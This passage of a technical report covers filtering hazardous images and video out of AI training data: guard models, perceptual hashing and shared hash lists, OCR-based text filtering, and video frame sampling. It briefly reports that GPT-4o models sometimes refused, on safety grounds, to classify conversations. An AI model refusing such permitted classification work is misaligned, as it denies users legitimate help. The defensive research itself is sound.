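In other comparisons, the dedicated guards outperform general models by a wider margin. Liu and colleagues' own guard had an F1 of 71% on images alone, compared with 44% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of the same size. But they drew the training and test images from the same datasets, as Helff and colleagues did. Fine-tuning trains a guard to apply a particular group of labellers' standard, and a general model that applies a different one loses points even if that standard is reasonable.

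All the general models in these comparisons are also well behind current ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92% on Barrios and Barrios' corrected image pairs, so today's best models would probably beat GPT-4o's results comfortably. For technical hazards, their wider knowledge probably helps more than a small guard model's training on nudity and violence.

However, Chi and colleagues found that two commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, sometimes refused on safety grounds to classify a conversation. The team counted each refusal as "unsafe", which probably contributed to GPT-4o's 49% false-positive rate on prompts. Commercial models may refuse more often when asked about possible weapons material. An AI company that runs its own model can train it to answer.

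Running a large model on every image in a corpus would take far more compute than running a small guard, so guard makers often use the large model to train the small one. Gemini 2 Flash labelled the training images for ShieldGemma 2, and Qwen3-VL-235B generated OmniGuard's explanations. The small model learns the large model's mistakes along with its correct answers. Before labelling a million laboratory pictures this way, a developer should have specialists check a sample of the large model's labels.

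## Can lists of known images help?

Lists can help a filter remove copies of images that people have already checked, but they can't find images that nobody has checked. People judge each listed image once and a program then looks for copies, whereas a classifier has to judge every image it receives. Companies find known child sexual abuse imagery with such lists, including in AI training data. No public body appears to keep a similar list for weapons-relevant procedures.

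### How a program recognises a copy

The program compares hashes, which are short strings of numbers calculated from files. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, identifies one exact file. If someone resaves an image at slightly lower quality, the new file looks the same but has a different hash. Thorley (2023), in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, describes such hashes as very precise but low in recall, because any change to the file prevents a match.

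A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the image. The main open example is PDQ, which the company now called Meta released in Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). The documentation for imghash, a software library that includes PDQ, gives the steps:

1. Shrink the image to 64 by 64 pixels and convert it to shades of grey.
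2. Blur it slightly by averaging neighbouring pixels.
3. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 4,096 brightness values as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad to fine.
4. Keep the strengths of the 256 broadest patterns, in a 16 by 16 grid.
5. Find the median of those 256 numbers, then write 1 for each number above it and 0 for the rest.

If f(x, y) is the brightness of a pixel, the strength of the pattern with frequencies u and v is, apart from a scaling factor:

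F(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) cos(π(2x + 1)u / 128) cos(π(2y + 1)v / 128)

The result is a 256-bit fingerprint. Resizing and recompression mostly alter fine detail, which the fingerprint leaves out, so they change only a few bits.

A program compares two images by counting the positions at which their fingerprints differ, called the Hamming distance. For example, 10110010 and 10100011 have a distance of 2. PDQ's instructions, as quoted on the software directory pkg.go.dev, recommend treating two images as a match if the distance is 31 or less. They also recommend discarding the fingerprint of any image that PDQ gives a quality score of 49 or less, since images with little detail are hard to tell apart.

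If the bits were independent coin flips, two unrelated images would differ in about 128 positions, and the chance of a distance of 31 or less would be below 1 in 10³⁶. Real images have more in common than independent coin flips do. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology*, from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, warns that very similar images of different things can match. Documents may be especially prone to this. When PDQ shrinks an A4 page to 64 pixels high, each pixel covers almost 5 millimetres of paper, so a line of print becomes a grey band. Two pages with the same layout could get similar fingerprints even if they cover different subjects.

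Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which many companies use to find abuse imagery, also produces perceptual hashes, but it is proprietary. For video, Meta offers two open methods. TMK+PDQF turns a whole video into a 256-kilobyte signature, while vPDQ fingerprints individual frames and counts how many similar frames two videos share. YouTube's own system, CSAI Match, detects known abuse videos.

Matching needs much less computing power than running a model. A PDQ fingerprint is 32 bytes, so a list of three million fits in about 100 megabytes of memory. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* places PDQ and PhotoDNA between exact hashes, which need the least computation, and machine-learning methods that compare what images depict.

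### Who keeps the lists

A company also needs a list to match against, and OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* warns developers that not every service supplies both the software and the list. Three organisations publish detailed figures about their lists. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) cover child sexual abuse. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that began with four technology companies in 2017, covers terrorist content. The table combines figures from NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, IWF's *All-time hash data* and GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026).

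| List | Size at the end of 2025 | What qualifies | Who checks it | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | More than 12.1 million hashes | Child sexual abuse imagery | NCMEC analysts, who review each file at least three times | 78 companies |
| IWF | 3,224,085 hashes | Child sexual abuse imagery that is criminal in the UK | Human assessors and a separate quality team | 54 subscribing members |
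| GIFCT | About 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items | Content from terrorists or violent extremists that fits set categories | Mainly the company that submits it | Members that have signed an information-sharing agreement |

The abuse lists are useful partly because the same files keep circulating. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, but only 13.9 million were unique. Images of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times in submissions over 20 years. Once an analyst has labelled a file, NCMEC's systems recognise it when another company reports it, so staff can focus on new material.

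GIFCT's checks are lighter. Its members can record whether they agree with an entry, but only about 2% of hashes had any such feedback at the end of 2025. A company that has deleted the original image also can't recheck its own entry. Each member therefore reviews matches on its own service and applies its own rules, rather than removing the content automatically.

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a smaller list, with hashes of 213,512 pieces of terrorist content, and warns that context often determines whether such material breaks a platform's rules or the law.

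### Does GIFCT's list include manuals?

Some manuals can go on the list, depending as much on who produced them as on what they teach. GIFCT (2021) defined one of its categories, "recruitment and instruction", as material that seeks to recruit followers, guide them or instruct them operationally. A training manual from a listed terrorist group could therefore qualify, but a university textbook containing the same procedure could not.

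GIFCT had a practical reason for this rule. When it reviewed its categories in 2021, member companies pointed out that even bomb-making instructions appear lawfully in forums about hunting, military training and fireworks. A rule against instructions alone would have covered a lot of material unrelated to terrorism. This is the same as the centrifuge problem, and GIFCT avoids much of it by looking at the source. That works for propaganda, which often has a logo or a known author, but it works less well for weapons-relevant diagrams, which may come from respectable publishers.

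About 92% of GIFCT's hashes have a label for the type of behaviour involved. Of those, 6.3%, or roughly 140,000 hashes, are in the recruitment and instruction category. *A Taxonomy for the Classification of Post-Organisational Violent Extremist & Terrorist Content* (Davey, Comerford and colleagues, 2021) proposed a separate class for instructional material, but GIFCT's 2025 figures still don't separate manuals from recruitment posters.

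GIFCT uses PDQ for images and TMK for videos, so a photographed page or a filmed demonstration would be on the list as a visual fingerprint. For PDFs, it hashes the text, so documents with similar wording get similar hashes. A scanned manual with no digital text would presumably need text recognition first. GIFCT added PDFs to cover attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda, and the list had only about 200 distinct PDFs at the end of 2025. Thorley, then GIFCT's director of technology, also put the number at about 200 in March 2023.

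Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, but GIFCT doesn't name it among the companies that use the database or are preparing to, which include Google, Meta and Microsoft. GIFCT says these companies focus mainly on material that users upload, so no one has publicly tested whether the database is useful for screening training data.

### Lists in use on training data

The best-documented case is LAION-5B, a set of 5.8 billion image links with captions, parts of which Stability AI used to train Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched it for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He combined PhotoDNA with cryptographic hashes, classifiers and a search for images similar to known ones. He told Tech Policy Press that, for the PhotoDNA step, his team submitted links to a Microsoft service that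 scanned them for known abuse images.

Gizmodo reported 3,226 suspected instances. Outside organisations confirmed many of them, and LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023. LAION had filtered the data for such material before releasing it, so these links had got past its classifiers and keyword checks.

LAION (2024) then removed 2,236 links, about one in 2.6 million, to make Re-LAION-5B, the version that MONET's builders used. LAION calls this figure an upper limit on the number of known abuse images still reachable through the links, because many of the links were probably dead. Stanford had found 1,008 live links.

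LAION matched exact hashes, not perceptual ones. It had calculated MD5 hashes for the dataset's images in early 2023 to detect whether anyone had swapped the image behind a link. It could therefore compare those hashes with the lists without downloading or looking at any suspected abuse images.

Exact matching can miss many images. The IWF supplied 2.2 million hashes and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection 14 million, but together these produced at most 1,147 of the 2,236 removals. At least 1,089, nearly half, came only from a list of 3,114 hashes from Thiel, which presumably came from images his team had already found in LAION-5B with the wider set of methods. Some of the images matched only by his list may have been altered copies of known images, and others may have been new to the official lists.

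To remove abuse images that weren't on any list, LAION also discarded images that scored above 0.95 on its nudity detector and had suspicious words in the accompanying text. Together, these steps removed about 65 million images, or some 29,000 for every link that matched a hash. That is a lot of collateral removal, but it amounts to only 1.1% of the dataset.

Amazon ran a much larger search in 2025. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the company compared its training data with hashes of known abuse images and removed the matches before training its models. Almost all the matches came from outside sources, including the public web. NCMEC received more than 1.1 million reports as a result.

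Many of those reports were wrong. Amazon told Bloomberg that it deliberately used an over-inclusive threshold, which produced "a high percentage of false positives". Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that a loose enough threshold makes harmless files match. NCMEC told her that Amazon's reports included neither the matching file nor its hash, so NCMEC couldn't tell from them how many were false.

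The precision of perceptual matching therefore depends on its threshold, but a loose threshold does less damage in a filter than in a reporting system. A developer with billions of images can discard a million harmless ones with little effect on the model, whereas a million poor reports waste investigators' time.

Other large AI companies search their training data for abuse imagery. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found and reported suspected cases. Meta and Anthropic said they search too, and Anthropic said it had not reported any such material from its training data.

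### What a list could do for weapons-relevant images

A list of weapons-relevant images would work best for posters, diagrams and manual pages that contain a whole procedure. If specialists confirmed that a poster was hazardous, a filter could remove every close copy, whatever its caption, file name or website, because the poster would be just as hazardous wherever it appeared.

A list of known images would work badly for the centrifuge photograph, because every copy has nearly the same hash, whether it appears in the vaccine course or the school worksheet. Lists suit abuse imagery better, because a victim's age is the same in every copy. IWF assessors sometimes can't tell from an image alone that it shows a child being abused and use police intelligence to decide, but they only have to decide once for each image.

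Hashing also can't match two different pictures of the same procedure. If someone films a titration from the other side of the bench or redraws a diagram, the new image has a different fingerprint. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) makes the same point about new abuse images, which companies need classifiers to find. People can also deliberately alter an image to avoid a match.

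A list of known weapons-relevant images would catch more if the same technical images recur often on the web, but nobody seems to have measured how often they do. Popular textbook diagrams probably have many copies, while an obscure laboratory video may have only one.

Someone would also have to build the list. NCMEC and the IWF have trained staff, fairly clear legal definitions, and reports from companies and the public. A weapons list would need specialists who could judge whether a diagram was useful to an attacker, and permission to store what they collected. Much of the material would be lawful, so the law would offer no obvious test for what belonged on the list.

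A shared list would be sensitive even if it contained only hashes. Thorley mentions signs that AI systems can partly reverse some hashing methods, but an attacker might not need to reconstruct any images. Anyone with the list and a large enough collection of web images could hash the collection and look for matches. The matches would be the pictures specialists had selected as most dangerous.

Publishing a cleaned dataset creates a similar risk, because people can compare it with the old version to see what is missing. LAION also removed tens of millions of other links, so that the comparison wouldn't reveal which few led to abuse imagery. The keeper of a weapons list could hold the hashes on its own server and let approved developers submit hashes for checking. It would still need to limit and monitor queries, since each match would confirm that an image was hazardous.

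A private list is more practical for now. When a developer's specialists confirm that an image is hazardous, the developer can store its PDQ fingerprint and use it to remove other copies from current and later corpora. The developer can also keep a list of harmless images that the classifier flagged, so that reviewers don't have to clear the same image again when it appears on the same kind of page.

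## How much can be caught by reading the text inside images?

Reading the text can probably catch most hazardous pages, slides and posters that are clearly printed and use several technical terms, but it misses all images that have no words. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the text in an image into machine-readable text. A developer can then pass that text to an existing filter, such as the blocklist and classifier that O'Brien and colleagues built. This approach reuses the best-tested kind of hazard filter and needs no hazardous pictures for training.

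The route has four steps:

1. A small detection model looks for writing in each image.
2. If it finds any, OCR software transcribes it.
3. A program joins the pieces in reading order and adds the caption and surrounding text.
4. The text filter scores the result.

The third step matters because the blocklist needs two matching terms. If a poster contains one term and its caption another, a filter that scores them separately will pass both.

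Much technical imagery, such as slides, scanned papers, screenshots and video frames with burned-in captions, contains text. Developers already run OCR on web images at scale. In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) describe using Baidu's free PaddleOCR software to label 20 million web images as training data for their model.

### Pipelines and page readers

The older kind of OCR is a pipeline of small models. One draws a box around each line of text, another reads the text in each box, and a program puts the lines in order. *PP-OCRv6* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Baidu's latest pipeline, which has at most 34.5 million parameters and covers 50 languages. On Baidu's own test, it read 94.1% of printed English samples correctly, but only 67.8% of handwritten ones.

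The newer kind is a VLM that takes an image of a whole page as input and writes out the text in reading order, usually with markup for headings, tables and formulas. DeepSeek-OCR works this way, as does olmOCR 2, a seven-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Some of the 2026 models are much smaller. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an Alibaba model with 0.8 billion parameters. Other systems combine the two approaches by first finding the regions of a page and then having a VLM read each one.

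Page readers are usually better at reading bad photographs. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares systems on the same pages captured in different ways. An older Baidu pipeline scored 84.7 out of 100 on flat scans and 38.0 on skewed pages, while the seven VLM-based systems stayed above 85. But Xia and colleagues list DeepSeek-OCR 2, also a page reader, at 61.3 on skewed pages.

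However, a page reader can produce fluent text that isn't on the page. On Baidu's test for this error, the best version of PP-OCRv6 was right 93.2% of the time, and four large VLMs were right 72.6% to 85.0% of the time.

This is a particular danger when the model has too few vision tokens, the units into which it encodes the image. Wei and colleagues found that DeepSeek-OCR got about 97% of the text right when a page had fewer than ten text tokens per vision token, but only about 60% at twenty. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) gives an example beyond that ratio. The model transcribed a 2,500-token passage almost perfectly, but at 3,000 tokens it made up half of the opening sentence. At 8,000 it wrote that the text was a placeholder for an image and contained nothing relevant, a sentence that a text filter would pass whatever was on the page.

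Standard benchmarks can miss invented text. Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) report in *olmOCR 2* that their first model invented text when given a blank page, because a bug had kept blank pages out of its training data. Fixing the bug left the overall benchmark score unchanged at 78.5.

### Speed and price

OCR is cheap per page if the developer runs an open model. *olmOCR* (2025) estimated that the first version of that system cost $190 per million pages on rented H100 chips, compared with $12,480 for GPT-4o. The table applies the same rental prices, $1.89 per A100-hour and $2.69 per H100-hour, to speeds that developers have published since. The PaddleOCR-VL speed comes from *Boosting Document Parsing Efficiency and Performance with Coarse-to-Fine Visual Processing* (2026), and the speeds for olmOCR 2 and LightOnOCR-2 come from *LightOnOCR* (2026). Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues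 measured the last speed in the table in *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026).

| System | Chip | Pages per second | Chip-hours per million pages | Cost per million pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv6, largest version | A100 | 3.4 | 81 | $150 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | A100 | 1.6 | 172 | $320 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | A100 | 2.3 | 120 | $230 |
| olmOCR 2 | H100 | 3.3 | 85 | $230 |
| LightOnOCR-2 | H100 | 5.7 | 49 | $130 |
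| OCRia-1 | B200 | 10.2 | 27 | $130 if a B200 costs $4.80 an hour |

The teams used different pages and settings, so small differences in the table mean little. The figures may also overstate the speed on separate image files. *GLM-OCR Technical Report* (2026) reports 1.86 pages per second on PDFs but only 0.67 images per second on standalone files. The smallest version of PP-OCRv6 doesn't need an AI chip and takes 0.2 seconds per image on an Intel server processor.

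Commercial services cost more. *DharmaOCR* (2026) lists Amazon Textract and Google Vision at $1,500 per million pages, and a Google generative AI service at $30,000. General-purpose models can also be slow. In *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), GPT-5.2 took 37.5 seconds per page and Gemini 3.1 Pro took 10.7.

### What OCR gets wrong

OCR makes few mistakes on clean modern pages. OvisOCR3's text on OmniDocBench, a standard set of 1,651 pages, has an edit distance of 0.026, or roughly 2.6 wrong, missing or extra characters per 100. But this result may overstate its accuracy, because models may have trained on the benchmark's pages. PureDocBench uses newly generated pages to reduce that risk, and OvisOCR3 scores 85.9 out of 100 on its clean images and 78.1 on its recaptured ones. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), which introduced PureDocBench, found that 58 earlier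 models lost an average of 11.6 points on the recaptured pages.

Old scans are even harder to read. The olmOCR benchmark consists of pass-or-fail checks, such as whether a given phrase appears in the output. olmOCR 2 passed 84.9% of the checks on tables and 83.7% on multi-column pages, but only 47.7% on old scans. DeepSeek-OCR passed 66.4% on multi-column pages and 33.3% on old scans. A filter would therefore do worst on material like the scanned 1950s plumbing manual.

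Handwriting also causes errors, which matters for notebooks and bottle labels. OvisOCR3 got 76 of 100 handwritten formulas right. Less common scripts used to be a serious weakness, but accuracy on them is improving quickly. OvisOCR2 scored 80.1 on documents in Latin scripts and 56.4 on others, while its successor scored 89.5 and 88.0. Rangapur and colleagues still report low scores for OCRia-1 on tables in Arabic, Greek and Korean.

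Some of these errors affect a hazard filter less than they affect a person reading the output. If OCR puts a number in the wrong table cell or reads two columns in the wrong order, a blocklist can still match most of the words. Markup can cause more harm. OCRia-1 puts HTML tags around subscripts, so a search for "H2O" would miss the formula unless the developer stripped the tags first. Many page readers also skip charts or treat them as pictures, which can leave their labels out of the transcript.

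### From a misread letter to a missed page

The character error rate, c, is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the number of characters in the correct text. If errors occur independently in each letter, the software reads a ten-letter technical term correctly with probability s = (1 − c)¹⁰. Even at an error rate of 5%, s is only about 60%.

Suppose a page contains n different ten-letter terms from the blocklist. The probability that at least two survive, so that the filter flags the page, is:

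P = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ − n s (1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹

| Character error rate | One term survives | Page with 2 terms flagged | Page with 5 terms flagged | Page with 10 terms flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2.6% | 77% | 59% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 9.8% | 36% | 13% | 58% | 92% |
| 15% | 20% | 4% | 26% | 61% |

The 2.6% row corresponds roughly to OvisOCR3 on clean pages. *A Free Lunch?* (2026) reports an error rate of 9.8% for a version of PP-OCRv6 adapted to historical text. The last row corresponds roughly to the better systems on Wild-OmniDocBench, a harder benchmark related to OmniDocBench. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) lists results on Wild-OmniDocBench for five page readers, with edit distances between 0.15 and 0.40.

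A blocklist therefore works well on a dense page, even with mediocre OCR, but poorly on a diagram with two labels. O'Brien and colleagues designed their blocklist for web documents, which usually contain far more words than a picture.

Real errors aren't independent. *Statistical Learning for OCR Text Correction* (2016) notes that OCR often turns one letter into several, such as "m" into "iii", and that poor print or a bad scan is a common cause. When errors cluster in a few words, more of the other words are read correctly, so the table may overstate the chance of misreading a single term. But page readers partly use context to identify words. Li and colleagues describe one that read 55.4% of scrambled text correctly before a change in its training raised this to 72.1%. Context helps less with an unfamiliar chemical name than with an ordinary word, so technical terms may have a higher error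 rate than the rest of the page.

The developer can let the blocklist match terms with up to two wrong letters. At an error rate of 9.8%, this raises a term's chance of matching from 36% to 93%, and the chance of flagging a page with two terms from 13% to 87%. But the filter would also flag more harmless pages, because different words can be only one letter apart, such as "descaling" and "rescaling". The classifier would then have to clear those pages.

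Loose matching has limits on poor scans. In *Fast Search with Poor OCR* (2019), about 60% of the outputs from Tesseract, a widely used free OCR program, were within two edits of the correct text. The rest would have needed an even looser match, and for some images Tesseract produced no words.

### What OCR noise does to a classifier

A trained classifier should tolerate errors better than a blocklist because it uses the whole passage. *Training and Prediction Data Discrepancies* (2018) reviews an experiment with simulated spelling errors in which even 40% noise caused little or no loss of accuracy. That experiment used older, simpler classifiers, and artificial misspellings may be easier to handle than real OCR errors.

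The result also depends on what the classifier has to decide. *Evaluating BERT-based Scientific Relation Classifiers for Scholarly Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) tested models that identify how two scientific concepts are related, for example whether one is part of the other. Classification of most kinds of relation held up under noise of around 10%, but classification of part-whole relations did not, and heavier noise did much more damage. Many words on a page indicate that it is about kettles, but only a few may show whether it explains how to descale one. I expect noise to make a hazard classifier miss instructions before it misses the topic.

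If the blocklist misses a page, the page never reaches the classifier, so the classifier's tolerance doesn't help. For text extracted from images, a developer could require one blocklist match instead of two, or send every transcript to the classifier and accept the extra computation.

The classifier can also learn from noisy text. *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation* (2021) does this with simulated OCR errors, which differ from typing mistakes. For example, OCR may read a handwritten "dog" as "dag" because the two words look alike.

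A simple test can estimate how much recall is lost to OCR. The developer takes documents that the text filter already catches, converts them to images, blurs or tilts some of them, and runs the filter on the OCR output. The share that the filter now misses is the estimate, though it applies only to material that resembles ordinary documents.

### Corpora made from scans

OCR also produces training text, which is a second reason to filter after OCR. Many PDFs contain only pictures of pages, so a text filter that runs before OCR will let them through, and the language model will later train on the text that OCR extracts.

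FinePDFs is an open corpus of about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million PDF documents. Its builders sent 368.8 million of 1.29 billion files, or 29%, to OCR, according to *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026). *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a language model trained partly on FinePDFs, reports that a small classifier decided whether to extract text already stored in each file or run OCR on pages that were only images.

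OCR errors do less harm when a model trains on the OCR text than when it trains on the images. If OCR garbles a term so badly that the filter misses it, a language model trained on that text gets the garbled term too, although it may still learn from the surrounding sentences. A model trained on the images gets the original page, including whatever the filter's OCR misread.

The developer needs to run the filter again whenever the OCR changes. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) reports redoing the OCR for some of its Slovene PDFs with modern tools because the existing text was so poor. A page that passed a blocklist because the old software misread its terms might not pass once the terms are legible.

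A rule that counts blocklist matches across a whole file would discard many long books, because a 600-page scanned encyclopaedia could easily contain two blocklisted terms by chance. This matters because *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* also found that a small share of web PDFs holds most of the text. Counting matches per page or per few pages would avoid much of that loss, but it could miss a procedure spread thinly over a chapter.

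### Images with nothing to read

OCR can't help with a silent film of a titration or an unlabelled drawing of a tap, because neither contains any text. A developer should therefore record them as "no text" rather than "safe", and send them to a filter that examines the picture.

A page reader can leave such images out of the text it extracts from an otherwise readable document. In its standard mode, OvisOCR3 replaces each figure with a tag that gives its position on the page, so a text filter could approve the page without any information about what the figure shows. The model can also write captions for figures, which averaged 6.9 out of 10 on 177 document pages when Xia and colleagues had a larger model grade them. But a blocklist won't match a caption that reads only "a person pours liquid into a flask".

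## How many frames of a long video must be checked?

To catch every step of a procedure, a filter must check a frame every few seconds, because some steps last no longer than that. Frames are the still images that make up a video, usually 25 or 30 per second, so an hour contains around 100,000. Running a guard model on all of them would take far too much compute, so video filters check a sample. Sampling limits recall before any classifier runs, since a filter can't flag a step that falls between two sampled frames.

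### The arithmetic of sampling

Suppose a program takes one frame every D seconds and a step lasts d seconds. If the step could start at any moment, the probability that at least one frame shows it is:

P(seen) = min(1, d / D)

Eight evenly spaced frames from an hour-long video are 450 seconds apart, so they catch a 20-second step about 4% of the time. Sampling one frame per second always catches the step but yields 3,600 images.

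Laboratory steps can be much shorter than 20 seconds. *LabInstruct* (2026), a benchmark for AI video generators, has 204 laboratory tasks based on existing videos. The simpler tasks have one to three actions and a target length of 4 seconds, while the longer ones have four to ten actions in about 12 seconds. The benchmark deliberately uses short procedures, so ordinary demonstrations are probably slower. Even so, filters should be designed for some steps of about 4 seconds.

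| Frames taken from a one-hour video | 20-second step seen | 4-second step seen | Harmless video flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 11% | 2% | 2% |
| 128 | 71% | 14% | 12% |
| 180 (one every 20 seconds) | 100% | 20% | 16% |
| 900 (one every 4 seconds) | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 3,600 (one per second) | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The last column assumes an image classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per frame and a rule that flags the video if any frame crosses the threshold. With n frames and independent errors, the false-positive rate for the whole video is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ. Neighbouring frames look alike, so their errors tend to coincide and the real rate would be lower. Even so, checking more frames could greatly increase the number of harmless videos removed unless the rule also changes, for example to require several flagged frames within a minute.

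One frame of a step may not be enough, because a single frame of a hand on a tap doesn't show whether the hand is opening or closing it. To guarantee two frames of every 4-second step, the program must take a frame every 2 seconds, or 1,800 an hour.

### Ways of choosing frames

The simplest method samples frames at a fixed rate. It works on any footage, but it uses as much compute on a title card as on a demonstration. *Kairos* (2026), a dataset of videos with detailed descriptions, samples one frame per second. Its annotation pipeline describes the first frame of each shot in full, then only what changes in later frames. For a cooking demonstration, this might produce something close to a list of steps, which a text filter could score.

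Alternatively, the program can take a fixed number of frames, n, spaced L/n seconds apart in a video of length L. Every video then costs about the same to check, but longer videos get sparser coverage. Cutting the video into clips first avoids much of this problem. NVIDIA's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes how the company prepared training data from about 20 million hours of video. NVIDIA cut the footage into clips of 2 to 60 seconds and gave eight frames from each to a VLM that wrote captions.

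Eight evenly spaced frames from a 60-second clip are 7.5 seconds apart, so they catch a 4-second step 53% of the time. If a procedure has ten such steps at irregular intervals and a filter needs to catch any three, it will succeed about 97% of the time. Eight frames from an hour-long video would almost never catch three.

Shot detection tries to place the frames more intelligently. A shot is a stretch of video without a cut, and the program takes one or more frames from each. PySceneDetect, a popular free tool, compares the mix of colours in successive frames and marks a cut when the change exceeds a threshold. It runs on ordinary processors. Souček and Lokoč (2020), in *TransNet V2*, describe a small neural network that does the same job:

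1. Shrink every frame to 48 by 27 pixels.
2. Take a window of 100 frames and compare each frame with the 50 before it and the 50 after it, using both colours and learned features.
3. Estimate the probability that each of the middle 50 frames belongs to a transition.
4. Mark runs of frames that score above 0.5 as transitions, and treat everything between two transitions as a shot.

In NVIDIA's comparison, PySceneDetect found 88% of the shot changes in a set of BBC nature documentaries and TransNetV2 found 95%. On ClipShots, a larger and harder collection, PySceneDetect found 60% and TransNetV2 found 77%, and most of PySceneDetect's detections were false. *CineTrans* (2025) reports a manual check in which PySceneDetect split 65.5% of videos correctly and TransNetV2 split 87.0%.

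For a hazard filter, missing a cut is worse than detecting a false one, because a missed cut can hide a whole shot while a false cut adds only one unnecessary frame. The pipeline in *Kairos* sets its threshold slightly in favour of recall for a similar reason.

But many instructional videos are a single long take of hands at a bench. Even a perfect shot detector will report only one shot in such a video, and one frame from an hour-long shot has a 0.6% chance of showing a given 20-second step. A simple remedy is to split any shot longer than 60 seconds, as NVIDIA's pipeline does. Footage of hand movements and object handling is a substantial part of NVIDIA's dataset, at 16% of the mix. The company built the dataset for training robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

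A program can also start with many frames and remove near-duplicates. It keeps the first frame, compares each later frame with the last one it kept, and discards the later frame if their hashes or embeddings are too similar. NVIDIA applies a related method to whole clips. It groups their embeddings into 10,000 clusters, looks for duplicates within each cluster, and keeps the copy with the highest resolution. This removed about 30% of the training data.

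In bench footage, the important change may occupy a small part of the picture. PDQ, the perceptual hash described earlier, converts images to shades of grey, so the colour change at the end of a titration might barely affect the fingerprint. The program could then discard the frame that shows when to stop. If the camera is hand-held and shaky, every frame differs from the last, so the program removes very little.

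Query-guided selection embeds each candidate frame, compares it with a description of the hazard, such as "someone spooning powder into a kettle", and passes the best matches to a more capable model. NVIDIA built a search engine of this kind to inspect its own training data, and it accepts either a phrase or an example video. The method still has to embed every candidate, and it has the weaknesses of phrase matching described earlier. In an hour of video filmed at one bench, every frame may match "laboratory work" about equally well, so the ranking could be close to arbitrary.

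A sensible approach to long videos is to cut them into clips of a minute or less, embed a frame every second or two, and send the VLM the frames from each clip that best match the search phrase, along with a few evenly spaced ones. The evenly spaced frames may show steps that the phrase doesn't describe. If a speech transcript already exists, a text filter can score it for almost nothing, and the transcript's timestamps can show which minutes to sample more densely.

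### SafeWatch

*SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) introduces an eight-billion-parameter guard model for video that uses versions of two of these methods. The model first divides a video into events. To train the program that does this, the researchers ran a shot detector on 742 videos, and people corrected the results, mostly by merging shots from the same event. On test videos, the program had an F1 score of 0.946, compared with 0.824 for TransNetV2, which wasn't designed to group shots into events.

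SafeWatch then takes one frame from each event. Chen and colleagues found this sufficient because unsafe behaviour tends to stay the same throughout an event. This assumption is reasonable for a fight, but a single event at a laboratory bench could contain every step of a procedure.

The second method selects parts of frames. SafeWatch measures how relevant each image patch is to each written rule and discards the least relevant patches. Dropping up to 90% of the patches reduced performance by less than 1%, but dropping 99% reduced accuracy from 72.6% to 55.9%. The selection reduced the time per video only slightly, from 4.2 seconds to 3.9.

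The accompanying dataset has 2 million clips. Several AI models proposed and debated the labels, a stronger model judged whether the models agreed, and people checked only a sample. This made labeling at that scale possible but let errors through.

### SafeLens

*SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) uses a cascade to reduce the cost of checking video. It takes between 2 and 20 frames from each video, at no more than one per second, and shrinks them to 384 by 384 pixels. A fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B, a VLM with two billion parameters, processes the frames and the written policy without generating text. A probe trained on the VLM's activations then estimates the probability of each of seven categories, six harmful and one safe.

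If the highest probability is at least 0.9, SafeLens accepts that category and stops. This takes about 0.04 seconds on one Nvidia B200 chip. On the team's validation clips, the probe reached this threshold in 67% of cases and was right in 94.9% of those.

When the probe is unsure about a clip, the clip goes through a slower process. A captioning model describes each frame, and the VLM receives the frames, the captions and the probe's probabilities. The VLM then writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. The team counts the captioner as part of the fast stage, although it runs only on these clips. The slow route takes about 5 seconds, mostly to generate text, and the average over all test clips was 1.76 seconds.

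To train SafeLens, Nahin and colleagues started with the 6.5% of SafeWatch's 2 million clips that is public. They found errors in the labels, such as a clip with unverified medical claims marked as safe. To remove harmful training examples, they estimated how much learning from each training clip i would help the model with each validation clip j:

I(i, j) = ∇ℓ(i) · ∇ℓ(j)

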